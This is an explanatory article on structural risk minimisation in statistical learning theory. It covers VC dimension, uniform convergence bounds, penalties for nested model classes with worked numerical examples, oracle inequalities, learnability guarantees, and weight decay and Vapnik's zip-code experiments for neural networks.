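# Structural risk minimisation: trading model complexity against fit, from nested classes to PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks

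## Training error, true error and the capacity of a model class

Structural risk minimisation (SRM) is a rule from statistical learning theory for deciding how complex a model to fit to limited data. A model that is too rigid does badly on both the training data and new cases, while a flexible enough model can match any training set, noise included, and then do badly on new cases. SRM, which goes back to the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, sorts candidate models into classes of increasing complexity and picks the model with the smallest sum of training error and a penalty for the complexity of its class. The penalty comes from a theorem about how much training error can differ from error on new data.

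### Two kinds of error

The simplest setting is binary classification, where a model gives each input one of two labels. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, imagines an underwater camera that photographs passing objects, and a model that must decide from an object's size and brightness whether it is a seabass. A learning procedure produces the model from m pictures labelled by hand. The model's training error is the share of those m pictures that it misclassifies. Its true error is the probability that it misclassifies a new picture from the same source. Older texts call these "empirical risk" and "true risk", which is where structural risk minimisation gets the "risk" in its name. We can compute the training error from the labelled pictures, but we can't compute the true error because it depends on an unknown probability distribution.

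Training error is connected to true error by the assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Every picture, in training or afterwards, comes from one fixed distribution and is drawn independently of the others. The distribution can have any shape, and the labels can be noisy. If the camera is moved to another river after training, the assumption fails and every guarantee below no longer holds. Sterkenburg notes that specialists disagree about how often real data satisfy the assumption.

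A learning procedure chooses a model from a model class, such as all the straight lines that divide the size-and-brightness square. The obvious procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which takes the model in the class with the lowest training error. *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1991) points out that least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of ERM.

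### Why the winner's training error misleads

Suppose first that someone fixes a single model before seeing any data. Each training example then works like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability equal to the true error, and the training error is the share of wrongs in m tosses. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a large gap ε between the two:

P( |training error − true error| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²)

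With m = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2·exp(−5), about 0.013. The training error and true error of a fixed classifier therefore differ by more than five percentage points in at most about 1.3% of samples of this size.

ERM breaks the condition because it picks the model after looking at the data. Abu-Mostafa (2012) illustrates this with coins in the Caltech lecture *Is Learning Feasible?*. A fair coin tossed ten times lands on heads every time with probability of about 0.1%. If a thousand fair coins are each tossed ten times, the chance that at least one shows ten heads is about 62% (the lecture slide gives 63%). Each coin stands for a model that guesses at random, each toss for a training example, and heads for a correct guess. At least one of the thousand models will therefore probably have a training error of zero, and ERM will select such a model even though its true error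 is 50%. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each coin separately, but it does not cover a coin chosen for its results.

The repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a class of M models, the chance that any of them has a gap above ε is therefore at most 2M·exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to the allowed failure probability δ and solving for ε gives a margin that covers all M models at once:

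ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2m) )

With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one model fixed in advance, 7.3 for a class of a thousand models and 9.4 for a class of a million. So if the best of the thousand models gets 12% of the training examples wrong, its true error is at most 19.3%, with probability at least 95%. The number of examples needed for a given margin grows only logarithmically with the size of the class. A margin of five points takes 738 examples for the single model and 2,120 for the thousand.

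Even the class of straight lines in the plane is infinite, though, and an infinite M makes the bound useless. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gets around this by using the fact that a computer stores each parameter in, say, 64 bits, so a class with one parameter has at most 2⁶⁴ members. For a simple threshold rule (label 1 below some number, 0 above it) and m = 1,000, the margin is then 15.5 points. This figure depends on how the machine stores numbers, and it is far too pessimistic. Two thresholds between the same pair of neighbouring data points label the whole sample identically, so when one misleads, the other does too, but the union bound counts them separately.

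### Counting labellings

A class's capacity is better measured by the number of different labellings it can produce on a sample. Thresholds can label m points on a line in only m + 1 of the 2^m possible ways. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, built their theory on this count. Their growth function is the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on any m points, and they proved that it either equals 2^m for every m or grows no faster than a fixed power of m.

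The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, marks the switch. A class shatters a set of points if its models can produce every possible labelling of the set. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if there is no largest. Thresholds have d = 1 because they can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, where the inside gets label 1, have d = 4. They cannot shatter five points, because a rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a lowest and a highest point must contain every other point, so it cannot exclude just one of the others.

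Straight lines in the plane have d = 3. They can shatter three points at the corners of a triangle, because some line separates any corner from the other two. They cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Lines also cannot shatter three points in a row, but the definition requires only one shattered set of size d. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) proves that flat boundaries in n dimensions have d = n + 1.

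A threshold has one adjustable number, a rectangle has four, and a line in the plane has three coefficients. It is tempting to conclude that the VC dimension is the parameter count under another name. It often coincides with it, but a counterexample that Burges credits to E. Levin and J. S. Denker shows how badly the two can come apart. The class consists of the rules that label a number x positive when sin(αx) is above zero and negative otherwise, with α as the only parameter. Place points at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, ask for any labels at all, and set

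α = π·(1 + the sum of 10^i over every point 10^(−i) that should be negative)

Suppose the first three points, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, should be labelled negative, positive and negative. Then α = π·(1 + 10 + 1000) = 1011π, and the three products αx are 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. Since the sine repeats every 2π, these are equivalent to 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π, where the sine is negative, positive and negative. The digits of α store the labels, and a real number can have any number of digits. MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* proves this for any number of points, so the class has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. No sine can give four evenly spaced points the labels positive, positive, negative, positive, but infinite VC dimension only requires that some set of each size can be shattered. Conversely, a finite class of a billion thresholds has a VC dimension of only 1.

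### Uniform convergence

A class has the uniform convergence property if, for any margin ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class has a training error within ε of its true error. The same sample size must work for every distribution. The central theorem of the field is that a class has this property exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

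The proof from finite d to uniform convergence is a more careful union bound. Imagine a second sample of m examples next to the real one. If some model's training error lies far from its true error, then there is a good chance that its error rates on the two samples also lie far apart. That comparison involves only 2m points, and on 2m points even an infinite class produces a finite number of labellings. Vapnik and Chervonenkis apply the union bound to the labellings and arrive at

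P( some model has a gap above ε ) ≤ 4·G(2m)·exp(−ε²m/8)

where G is the growth function and m is at least 2/ε². If G grows like a power of m, the exponential wins in the end. For lines in the plane and 2m = 2,000 points, a later and sharper count, known as Sauer's lemma, puts G at no more than about 1.3 billion, while 2^2000 has 603 digits.

If d is infinite, the class shatters some set of 2m points for every m. When the examples come from such a set, a training sample of m examples shows at most half of the points. The class allows every labelling of the rest, so the sample carries no information about their labels. For any learning procedure, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David construct a distribution on which some model in the class has zero true error, but the procedure has a true error of 1/8 or more with probability at least 1/7. They summarise this as "If someone can explain every phenomenon,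 his explanations are worthless." They also show that uniform convergence requires (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, with upper and lower bounds that match up to constant factors. This makes the VC dimension the right measure for guarantees that must hold for every distribution.

An infinite VC dimension rules out a guarantee for all distributions at once, but a rule may still work well on a particular distribution. Burges gives the example of the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. It has zero training error and infinite VC dimension, yet it can work well.

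The theorem also needs a measurability condition, which textbooks tend to omit. The proof assigns a probability to the event that some model in the class has a training error far from its true error, and for an infinite class that event may not be measurable. Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026), in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, constructed a class with d = 1 and a learner that fits every training set perfectly but fails to generalise. The class contains a chain of ever larger sets, each of probability zero. The correct label is 1 everywhere, and the learner returns the smallest set in the chain that covers the examples it has seen, so it errs on a new example with probability one. At every sample size, this happens on a collection of samples so large that any event containing it has probability one. Unlike earlier examples of this kind, this one needs no extra axioms of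 set theory.

Measurability seems unlikely to cause problems in practice. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, worked out how little regularity the standard proof needs when the class contains the correct labelling, and checked the main results in the proof language Lean. On the usual input spaces, it is enough for a model's output to be a jointly measurable function of its parameters and input. Lines, rectangles and neural networks with a fixed architecture all meet this condition.

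### Approximation error and estimation error

Uniform convergence justifies ERM. Suppose the training error and true error of every model in the class differ by at most ε. Then the true error of the model that ERM picks is at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is no higher than that of the best model in the class, the one with the lowest true error, and that model's training error is at most its true error plus ε. So the true error of ERM's model is at most 2ε above that of the best model.

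Even the best model in a class may be poor, so it helps to split the true error into two parts. The approximation error is the lowest true error in the class, including any error caused by label noise that no model could predict. The estimation error is the chosen model's true error minus the approximation error. If the best straight line misclassifies 10% of the pictures and the line that ERM finds misclassifies 13%, the approximation error is 10 percentage points and the estimation error is 3. More data reduces the estimation error but does not change the approximation error.

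A larger class can only lower the approximation error, but it tends to raise the estimation error. Burges describes a botanist with a photographic memory who refuses to call a new plant a tree because its number of leaves matches none she has seen. She illustrates high estimation error, while her lazy brother, who calls anything green a tree, illustrates high approximation error.

The VC dimension gives a bound on the estimation error before anyone collects data, but the approximation error depends on the unknown data distribution, and only knowledge of the problem can suggest which classes will keep it low. ERM therefore leaves the user to guess the right class. SRM uses the data to help choose the class, with a penalty on classes of higher capacity.

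### Where the theory came from

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted their results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968 in a note in the proceedings of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, regards that note as the true beginning of the field. Although the note was limited to three pages, Vapnik and Chervonenkis used some of the space to explain that a uniform law of large numbers "is necessary in the construction of learning algorithms". Their 1971 paper supplied the proofs. The SRM rule dates from their 1974 book on pattern recognition, which appeared in German in 1979. An English edition of Vapnik's *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data* followed in 1982.

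Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, described the theory as purely theoretical until the 1990s. By 1991 he was at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where colleagues were training neural networks to read handwritten zip codes. The paper from that year compares ERM and SRM for an audience of neural-network researchers. It reports that plain ERM gave the zip-code network an error of 5.1% on test digits, while two training methods based on SRM reduced the error of the same architecture to 4.1% and 3.95%.

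## Scoring nested classes and picking one

SRM extends ERM from one class to a structure, a sequence of classes of growing capacity, each containing the one before. A class's score is the lowest training error of any model in it, plus a penalty that grows with its VC dimension. Vapnik calls this sum the guaranteed risk because, with high probability, the true error of the model with the lowest training error is no higher.

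### The procedure

1. Before looking at the training data, fix the classes, each with a finite VC dimension, and give class k a weight w(k). The weights must sum to at most 1.
2. In each class, find the model with the lowest training error.
3. Add the penalty for the class, which depends on the number of examples m, the VC dimension d, the weight w(k) and the allowed failure probability δ.
4. Return the model with the smallest sum.

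A structure might consist of polynomials ordered by degree or decision trees ordered by depth; the next section deals with how to choose one.

The lowest training error cannot rise along the sequence, because every model in one class also belongs to the next. If the errors from step 2 do rise, the training algorithm has missed a minimum. This can happen even with linear classifiers. According to the University of British Columbia's 2022 lecture notes on learning theory, finding the linear classifier with the fewest training errors is NP-hard when none is perfect, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The guaranteed risk still holds after a missed minimum, because the bound covers every model in the class, but a lower sum may exist.

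The procedure ends even if the sequence of classes is infinite. In the UBC notes, it goes through the classes in order, keeps the lowest sum so far, and stops once the penalties of all the remaining classes are larger than that sum. Training error can't be negative, so no later class could have a lower sum.

### Where the penalty comes from

The penalty is a uniform convergence bound solved for the gap between training error and true error. Vapnik's 1991 paper starts from this inequality, which it states without proof:

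P( some model in the class has a gap above ε ) < (2em/d)^d · exp(−ε²m)

Here e is 2.718..., and (2em/d)^d is an upper limit on the number of labellings that a class of VC dimension d can produce on 2m points. It does the job that the number of models M did in the union bound for finite classes. To find the penalty, set the right-hand side equal to δₖ, the failure probability allowed for class k, and take logarithms:

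d·ln(2em/d) − ε²m = ln δₖ

Since ln(2em/d) equals ln(2m/d) + 1, this rearranges to

ε = √( [d(ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(1/δₖ)] / m )

With probability at least 1 − δₖ, no model in the class has a gap larger than this ε.

The penalty depends mostly on m/d, the number of examples per unit of VC dimension. Ignoring the small δₖ term, the penalty reaches 1 when m/d is about 2.7, which makes the bound vacuous. In his 1999 overview, Vapnik counts a sample as small when m/d is below 20, and recommends SRM for that situation because a low training error alone no longer implies a low true error. At a ratio of 20, the penalty is still 48 percentage points. It falls to 10 points at a ratio of about 840 and to 5 points at about 4,000.

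### Splitting the failure probability

The inequality above covers one class, but SRM compares several. The bounds for all of them must hold at once, because we don't know beforehand which class SRM will pick. If the bound for each of four classes had a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 20%, and with infinitely many classes there would be no guarantee.

The weights solve this by dividing δ among the classes. Class k gets the failure probability δₖ = w(k)δ. By the union bound, the chance that any class fails is at most the sum of these shares, and since the weights sum to at most 1, the total is at most δ. Putting w(k)δ in place of δₖ gives the full penalty:

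penalty(k) = √( [d(ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(1/(w(k)δ))] / m )

Vapnik's 1991 formula has plain δ where this one has w(k)δ. Many presentations of SRM omit the weights. Sterkenburg's explanation is that only finitely many classes could be selected for any finite sample, so one can imagine giving those equal weights and ignoring the rest. A user with N classes and no preference among them would naturally give each a weight of 1/N. An infinite sequence can't have equal weights, but *Understanding Machine Learning* gives two schemes, w(k) = 2^(−k) and w(k) = 6/(π²k²), whose weights sum to 1. A user who expects a good model in a particular class can give that class more weight.

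A class's weight has only a weak effect on its penalty, because it enters the formula through a logarithm. With m = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and d = 50, a class of weight 1/4 has a penalty of 18.8 points, and a class of weight one in a million would have a penalty of 19.1. The choice of weighting scheme matters more far along an infinite sequence. For the hundredth class, 2^(−k) adds 69 to the sum under the square root, while 6/(π²k²) adds only 9.7.

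The weights must not depend on the training data. The union bound adds up shares of δ that the user fixed in advance, so it does not apply if the user gives the largest share to the winning class after seeing the data. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) lists this requirement among the restrictions that a newer method might lift.

### Four classes, worked through

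The table compares four nested classes with VC dimensions of 10, 50, 200 and 1,000, using m = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Each class has weight 1/4, which gives it a failure probability of 0.0125. The training errors are invented, and the other figures are calculated from the formula.

| VC dimension d | Lowest training error | Penalty at m = 10,000 | Sum at m = 10,000 | Sum at m = 100,000 | Sum at m = 1,000,000 |
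|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.395 | 0.334 | 0.312 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.188 | **0.308** | 0.188 | 0.144 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.335 | 0.395 | **0.186** | 0.105 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.632 | 0.642 | 0.261 | **0.103** |

For d = 50, the VC term is 50 × (ln 400 + 1), or about 349.6, and the term for the failure probability is ln 80, or about 4.4. Their sum divided by 10,000 is 0.0354, and the square root of that is 0.188. Adding the training error of 0.12 gives 0.308, the smallest sum in the column. So SRM picks the class with d = 50, and with probability at least 95% the true error of its model is at most 30.8%. ERM over all four classes would pick the model with a training error of 1% from the class with d = 1,000. The bound for that model is 64.2%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from random guessing.

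A user who follows the UBC loop would never train the two largest classes. Their penalties, 0.335 and 0.632, both exceed 0.308, the best sum found by the time the class with d = 50 has been scored.

More data favours larger classes. If the training errors stay the same, d = 200 has a slightly lower sum than d = 50 at 100,000 examples, and d = 1,000 has the lowest sum from about 890,000. At a million examples, the sums are 0.103 for d = 1,000 and 0.105 for d = 200. Holding the training errors fixed is artificial, because a class of VC dimension 1,000 can fit a good deal of noise in 10,000 examples but much less in a million, so its training error would normally rise as the sample grew. It would stay at 1% only if the class contained a model that was nearly that good on new data.

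The penalty is an upper limit on the gap, and the actual gap may be far smaller, so the first column of sums does not rank the models by true error. For example, the model from the class with d = 1,000 could still have a true error of 2%. SRM picks the class with the smallest upper bound on true error. Since the penalty has to hold for every distribution, it also counts capacity that may not matter for the distribution at hand. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm* stresses the extreme case, a class of infinite VC dimension whose complexity on the actual distribution is finite. SRM with the VC penalty can never choose such a class. The remedy is a penalty that uses the data, and Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi show in *Model Selection and Error Estimation* that any good estimate of the error can be turned into one.

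### The constants can change the choice

Published versions of the penalty agree on the square root of d/m, up to a logarithm, but they differ in the constants. The UBC notes derive, for the same failure probability per class,

√( 2d(ln(m/d) + 1)/m ) + √( ln(1/(w(k)δ)) / (2m) )

For d = 50 and m = 10,000, this comes to 0.266, compared with 0.188 from Vapnik's formula. The sum is then 0.386, still the lowest of the four, so the choice stays the same.

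The inequality that Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 has a factor of 8 in the exponent and a factor of 4 in front. With the same limit on the number of labellings, it gives penalties almost three times as large. The penalty for d = 50 becomes 0.533 and the sum 0.653. The sum for d = 10 is 0.571, which is the lowest, so d = 10 is selected, with a model that gets 30% of its training examples wrong. Neither bound guarantees that the selected model beats a coin toss, and a lowest sum above 0.5 is a sign that the sample is too small for this kind of penalty.

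The user should therefore choose one version of the bound before training. They can also compute two versions and keep the lower value, but each then needs a failure probability of δ/2, because both have to hold.

### A smaller penalty at low training error

Vapnik's 1991 paper also gives a form of the penalty that is tighter when the training error is low. It uses the fact that training error fluctuates less by chance for a model that rarely errs. For a model fixed in advance with true error T, the standard deviation of the training error is √(T(1 − T)/m), which is largest at T = 1/2 and less than a third as large at T = 2%. The ordinary penalty must cover the largest fluctuations in the class, which probably come from a model that errs about half the time, while the user cares about a model that rarely errs.

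Vapnik accordingly divides the gap by √T, which is close to the standard deviation (apart from the factor of √m) when T is small:

P( some model has (T − training error)/√T above ε ) < (2em/d)^d · exp(−ε²m/4)

Write A for the square of the ordinary penalty and t for the training error. Setting the right-hand side equal to w(k)δ gives ε = 2√A, so with the required probability every model in the class satisfies

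T − t ≤ 2√(A·T)

This is a quadratic inequality in √T, and solving it gives

T ≤ t + 2A·(1 + √(1 + t/A))

When the training error is zero, the penalty is 4A. (The paper gives 2A, which does not follow from its own formula.) If the ordinary penalty is 0.1, then A = 0.01 and the low-error penalty is 0.04. The advantage grows with the sample size. Apart from the logarithm, A shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so halving the low-error penalty takes about twice as much data, while halving the ordinary penalty takes about four times as much.

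The low-error form gives a tighter bound exactly when the ordinary guaranteed risk is below 1/4. With 10,000 examples, every ordinary guaranteed risk is above 1/4, so the low-error form doesn't help, and for d = 50 it would raise the bound from 30.8% to 33.9%. With a million examples, it lowers the bound for d = 1,000 from 10.3% to 5.3%, and the bound for d = 200 from 10.5% to 8.7%. The near tie in the table becomes a clear advantage for the largest class.

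### The oracle inequality

The guaranteed risk bounds the true error of the model that SRM returns, but it doesn't by itself show that SRM chose well, since another class might contain a much better model. To show that SRM chose well, we have to compare its model with the best one available. The argument is the same one that justified ERM, with the penalty in place of a fixed ε.

Let ĥ be the model that SRM returns and h* the model with the lowest true error in any of the classes. The class of h* means the smallest class that contains it. Assume that the bound holds in all classes at once, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Then

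true error of ĥ

≤ training error of ĥ + penalty for the class of ĥ

≤ training error of h* + penalty for the class of h*

≤ true error of h* + 2 × penalty for the class of h*

The first step applies the bound to ĥ. The middle step uses only the definition of SRM, under which ĥ has the smallest sum, so its sum can't exceed that of h*. The last step applies the bound to h* in the other direction.

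The result is an oracle inequality, named for an imaginary adviser who knows which class contains the best model. The user can't compute the last line of the derivation, because it contains the true error of h* and the penalty for a class that can't be identified without knowing the data distribution. The user can compute the line after the opening step, which is the guaranteed risk and consists of a training error and a known penalty. Whenever the bound holds, the guaranteed risk is no larger than the last line, so it is at least as tight a bound on the chosen model's true error.

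Suppose that the lowest true errors in the four classes are 31%, 13%, 7% and 5%, and that m is 10,000. The best model is then in the class with d = 1,000, and the inequality limits SRM's true error to 0.05 + 2 × 0.632, or 131%, which is vacuous. The derivation also holds with any other model in place of h*, so we can use whichever gives the lowest limit. The limit is 50.0% with the best model from the d = 10 class and 50.6% with the best from the d = 50 class. Both are higher than the guaranteed risk of 30.8%.

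The UBC notes sharpen the inequality by treating h* differently from ĥ. The data selected ĥ, so only a bound for the whole class covers it. But h* depends on the distribution alone, so it counts as a model fixed in advance, and Hoeffding's inequality is enough for the last step. With half of δ for each step, the limit becomes

true error of h* + penalty for the class of h* (at δ/2) + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

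The last term is only 1.4 percentage points at m = 10,000. Against the best model with d = 50, the limit falls from 50.6% to 33.2%.

The oracle inequality adds to the guaranteed risk a statement about the procedure that holds before any data are collected. If the user had known in advance to run ERM on the class with d = 50 alone, the same argument would have given a limit of 50.55%, compared with 50.63% for SRM. Not knowing the right class raises the limit by less than a tenth of a point here, entirely because of the weight of 1/4.

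Sterkenburg defends SRM by pointing out how little this adds to the error term. He compares ERM on a class of VC dimension 100 with SRM on a hundred nested classes of VC dimension 1 to 100, equally weighted. If the best model is in the class with d = 25, the error term for SRM is about half that for ERM. If it is only in the largest class, SRM's term is about 2% larger by his formula. A user who doesn't know whether a simple model will do can therefore expect to lose little by using SRM and may gain a lot. Sterkenburg admits that the small loss is no reassurance if the bound for the largest class was useless to begin with.

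Sterkenburg answers that the guaranteed risk lets the user notice a poor choice of classes. If SRM returns a model with high training error from an early class, the penalty is small, so the true error is probably high too. If it returns a model from a class far along the sequence, the good models were not where the user expected them, and the bound is weak. In either case the user should redesign the classes and then use fresh data, since the old sample has influenced the new design. Sterkenburg also cautions that the 95% is the share of training samples for which the bounds hold, and does not by itself mean a 95% chance that this particular model's true error is within its bound.

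### Three strengths of guarantee

Learning theory has three standard guarantees that a learning procedure may satisfy. Under each one, given enough examples, the true error of the model the procedure returns is at most ε above that of some other model in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantees differ in what the number of examples may depend on.

| Guarantee | The number of examples may depend on | Example |
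|---|---|---|
| PAC learnability | ε and δ | ERM on a class of finite VC dimension |
| Nonuniform learnability | ε, δ and the comparison model | SRM on a sequence of such classes |
| Universal consistency | ε, δ, the comparison model and the data distribution | Memorising the examples, if the possible inputs can be numbered |

The PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee is the strongest of the three because it gives a sample size that works for every distribution and every comparison model. Only classes of finite VC dimension have it. SRM has the middle guarantee on any class that is the union of a sequence of classes of finite VC dimension, which follows from the oracle inequality. SRM comes within ε of a model in class k if there are enough examples to make the penalty for class k at most ε/2.

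A polynomial classifier on a line labels a number x by the sign of a polynomial. Classifiers of degree up to n have VC dimension n + 1, but the class of all polynomial classifiers has infinite VC dimension, so no PAC guarantee is possible for it. SRM ordered by degree, with weights 6/(π²k²) and δ = 0.05, needs about 18,500 examples to come within 10 percentage points of the error of any polynomial of degree 3, and about 209,000 for degree 50. No number of examples is enough for all degrees, and the user does not know the degree of the best polynomial, so the guarantee can't determine how many examples to collect. *Understanding Machine Learning* concedes that PAC learnability is the only useful notion for that purpose, but it gives two other uses for SRM's guarantee. The guarantee comes with a bound on the true error of the returned model, and it lets the user state prior knowledge precisely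 through the classes and their weights.

For binary classification, SRM can work on a class exactly when some procedure has the middle guarantee on it. Suppose some procedure does. Let group k contain every model for which the procedure needs at most k examples to come within 1/8 of the model's error with probability 6/7. Together, the groups cover the whole class. Each group has finite VC dimension. If one did not, the lower bound for such classes would give the procedure an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, which contradicts the definition of the group. SRM can therefore use the groups as its sequence of classes.

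ERM can't replace SRM here, because Sterkenburg proves that ERM lacks the middle guarantee on every class of infinite VC dimension. He fixes a comparison model and takes 2m equally likely points that the class shatters. Each point gets the comparison model's label with probability 2/3 and the opposite label otherwise. In a sample of m examples, many points appear exactly once, and about a third of those have noisy labels. ERM fits all the noisy labels on these points, because the class allows any labelling. However large the sample, ERM's true error is at least 1/48 above the comparison model's with probability greater than 1/45. The theorem leaves open whether methods that trade fit against complexity less explicitly than SRM, such as cross-validation, have similar guarantees.

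When there are infinitely many possible inputs, any structure the user chooses for SRM leaves out some labelling, because no sequence of classes of finite VC dimension contains them all. For the same reason, no procedure has the middle guarantee for the class of all labellings.

### Why consistency is weak

Universal consistency avoids that limit because it is a weaker guarantee. Vapnik's 1999 overview states that SRM converges to the best possible true error with probability one, whatever the distribution, if the structure is what he calls admissible. Each class must have a finite VC dimension and contain only bounded functions, and the classes together must come arbitrarily close to every function in the full set. They don't have to contain every function in that set, which is how SRM can approach the best labelling with no guarantee of how quickly.

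A weakness of universal consistency is that the number of examples needed may depend on the unknown distribution, so the user can never tell whether the sample is large enough. *Understanding Machine Learning* illustrates this with a procedure called Memorize, which stores the training examples and gives each new input the majority label among stored examples of exactly that input. If it has never seen the input, it returns a fixed default label. If the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, Memorize is universally consistent for all labellings. As the sample grows, any input with a noticeable probability appears repeatedly, and the unseen inputs become so rare in total that errors on them hardly matter.

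Yet Memorize does not generalise at all. Suppose there are a billion equally likely inputs, the correct label is always 1 and the default is 0. After a million examples, Memorize still gets 99.9% of new inputs wrong. It is still consistent, because with tens of billions of examples it would do very well. But its consistency depends on being able to number the inputs. If they are drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, the same input practically never comes up twice, and Memorize is not consistent.

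Consistency is also easy to add to a procedure that lacks it. *Understanding Machine Learning* describes how to do this when the inputs can be numbered. The learner runs SRM and, if the guaranteed risk is not small enough, discards the result and runs Memorize instead. This combined procedure is consistent for all labellings, but on any sample of realistic size it is no better than SRM with a poor fallback. Knowing that only one of two procedures is consistent therefore gives a user little help in choosing between them.

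The guarantees also differ in what the user can do after a bad result. If ERM on a class of finite VC dimension returns a model with a high true error, the bound on the estimation error shows how much of that error more data could remove, and a large remainder means that the class is poor. With SRM, the user can try other weights or another way of dividing the models into classes. When a procedure is merely consistent, a high error could come from too little data or from the method, and no bound distinguishes the two.

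## Choosing the nested classes before seeing the data

The bounds of the previous section hold for any structure the user fixes before looking at the training data, but they give no method for building one. In the 1991 paper, Vapnik suggests three ways to build a structure for a neural network. All three resemble what people already do for practical reasons when they train networks.

### Three structures for a neural network

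One way to build nested classes is to order networks by size. Class k contains the fully connected networks with k units in a given hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). A network with eight hidden units can compute the same function as any network with seven if the extra unit's output has zero weight, so each class contains the one before.

Another way to build nested classes is to fix the architecture and limit the size of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These are unrelated to the class weight w(k), so θ denotes the full list of them. The norm ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Class k contains the networks with ‖θ‖ below a cap Cₖ, and the caps increase with k.

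Vapnik's remaining structure blurs the input before the network receives it. A smoothing kernel replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and a parameter β sets the width of the blur. The smallest class allows only heavy blurring, and larger classes also allow lighter blurring, which preserves more detail.

However, blurring alone may not reduce capacity. In *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, a companion paper in the same proceedings, Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues point out that their smoothing kernel is an invertible linear operation, so a linear classifier can undo it. Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and blurring turns them into 0.6a + 0.4b and 0.4a + 0.6b. The difference between the blurred pixels is 0.2(a − b). A classifier can still use the contrast a − b, but its weights must be five times as large. Smoothing therefore has an effect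 only when the weights are also limited, and Guyon and colleagues found no benefit from it without that limit.

### Why capping the norm amounts to weight decay

Few people train a network under an explicit cap. The usual method, weight decay, adds a penalty to the training loss E(θ), a smooth stand-in for the training error such as the average squared difference between output and label. Training then minimises

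E(θ) + γ‖θ‖²

where γ is a positive number that the user sets. The name comes from what the penalty does in gradient descent: at each step it shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction.

Suppose that θ* minimises this sum, and let C be its norm. For any other θ with a norm of at most C,

E(θ*) + γC² ≤ E(θ) + γ‖θ‖² ≤ E(θ) + γC²

The left inequality holds because θ* minimises the sum, and the right one because the norm of θ is at most C. Subtracting γC² from both ends leaves E(θ*) ≤ E(θ). θ* therefore has the lowest training loss of all networks with norm at most C, so weight decay is the same as minimising the loss within one class of Vapnik's structure.

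With a single weight and the loss (θ − 3)², for example, plain minimisation gives θ = 3. Weight decay with γ = 0.5 gives θ = 2, which is also the best value under a cap of 2, and γ = 2 gives θ = 1. A larger γ corresponds to a lower cap, so lowering γ moves through the structure from small classes to large ones.

The argument shows that every γ corresponds to some cap. The converse, that every cap corresponds to some γ, needs a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), and Vapnik states the equivalence for that case. The loss of a multilayer network is not convex in its weights, so as γ falls, the best norm may jump from a low value to a high one, skipping the caps in between. Training may also stop at a poor minimum.

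The bound requires classes fixed in advance, but the user learns a network's norm only after training. The user can list caps on the norm beforehand, say 1, 2, 4 and 8, and assign each trained network to the smallest class that contains it. The bound covers every model in that class, so it still holds if training did not find the one with the lowest loss.

If the nested classes are linear classifiers with increasing caps on the norm of the weights, they all have the same VC dimension. A linear classifier labels an input by the sign of a weighted sum, and dividing all the weights by a hundred leaves every sign unchanged. Any linear classifier can therefore be rescaled to meet any cap. The norm affects capacity only when the size of the output matters as well as its sign, as it does with the margins in the next section.

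### The zip-code results

Vapnik's evidence that such structures help comes from digits in a US Postal Service database, with 9,709 training and 2,007 test examples. The baseline is a five-layer network trained by ERM. Human readers get about 2.5% of the digits wrong. The table shows his error rates, with the approximate number of misclassified test digits added for each.

| Method | Test error | Test digits wrong |
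|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5.1% | 102 |
| Special form of weight decay | 4.1% | 82 |
| Smoothing of the input | 3.95% | 79 |
| Local estimation | 3.3% | 66 |

The special form of weight decay is a training algorithm called double backpropagation. *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1991) describes it as minimising how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. In a linear model, the sensitivity of the output to each input is the weight on that input, so penalising the squared sensitivity is ordinary weight decay. In a multilayer network the two penalties differ, so the 4.1% figure is not a test of a plain cap on the norm.

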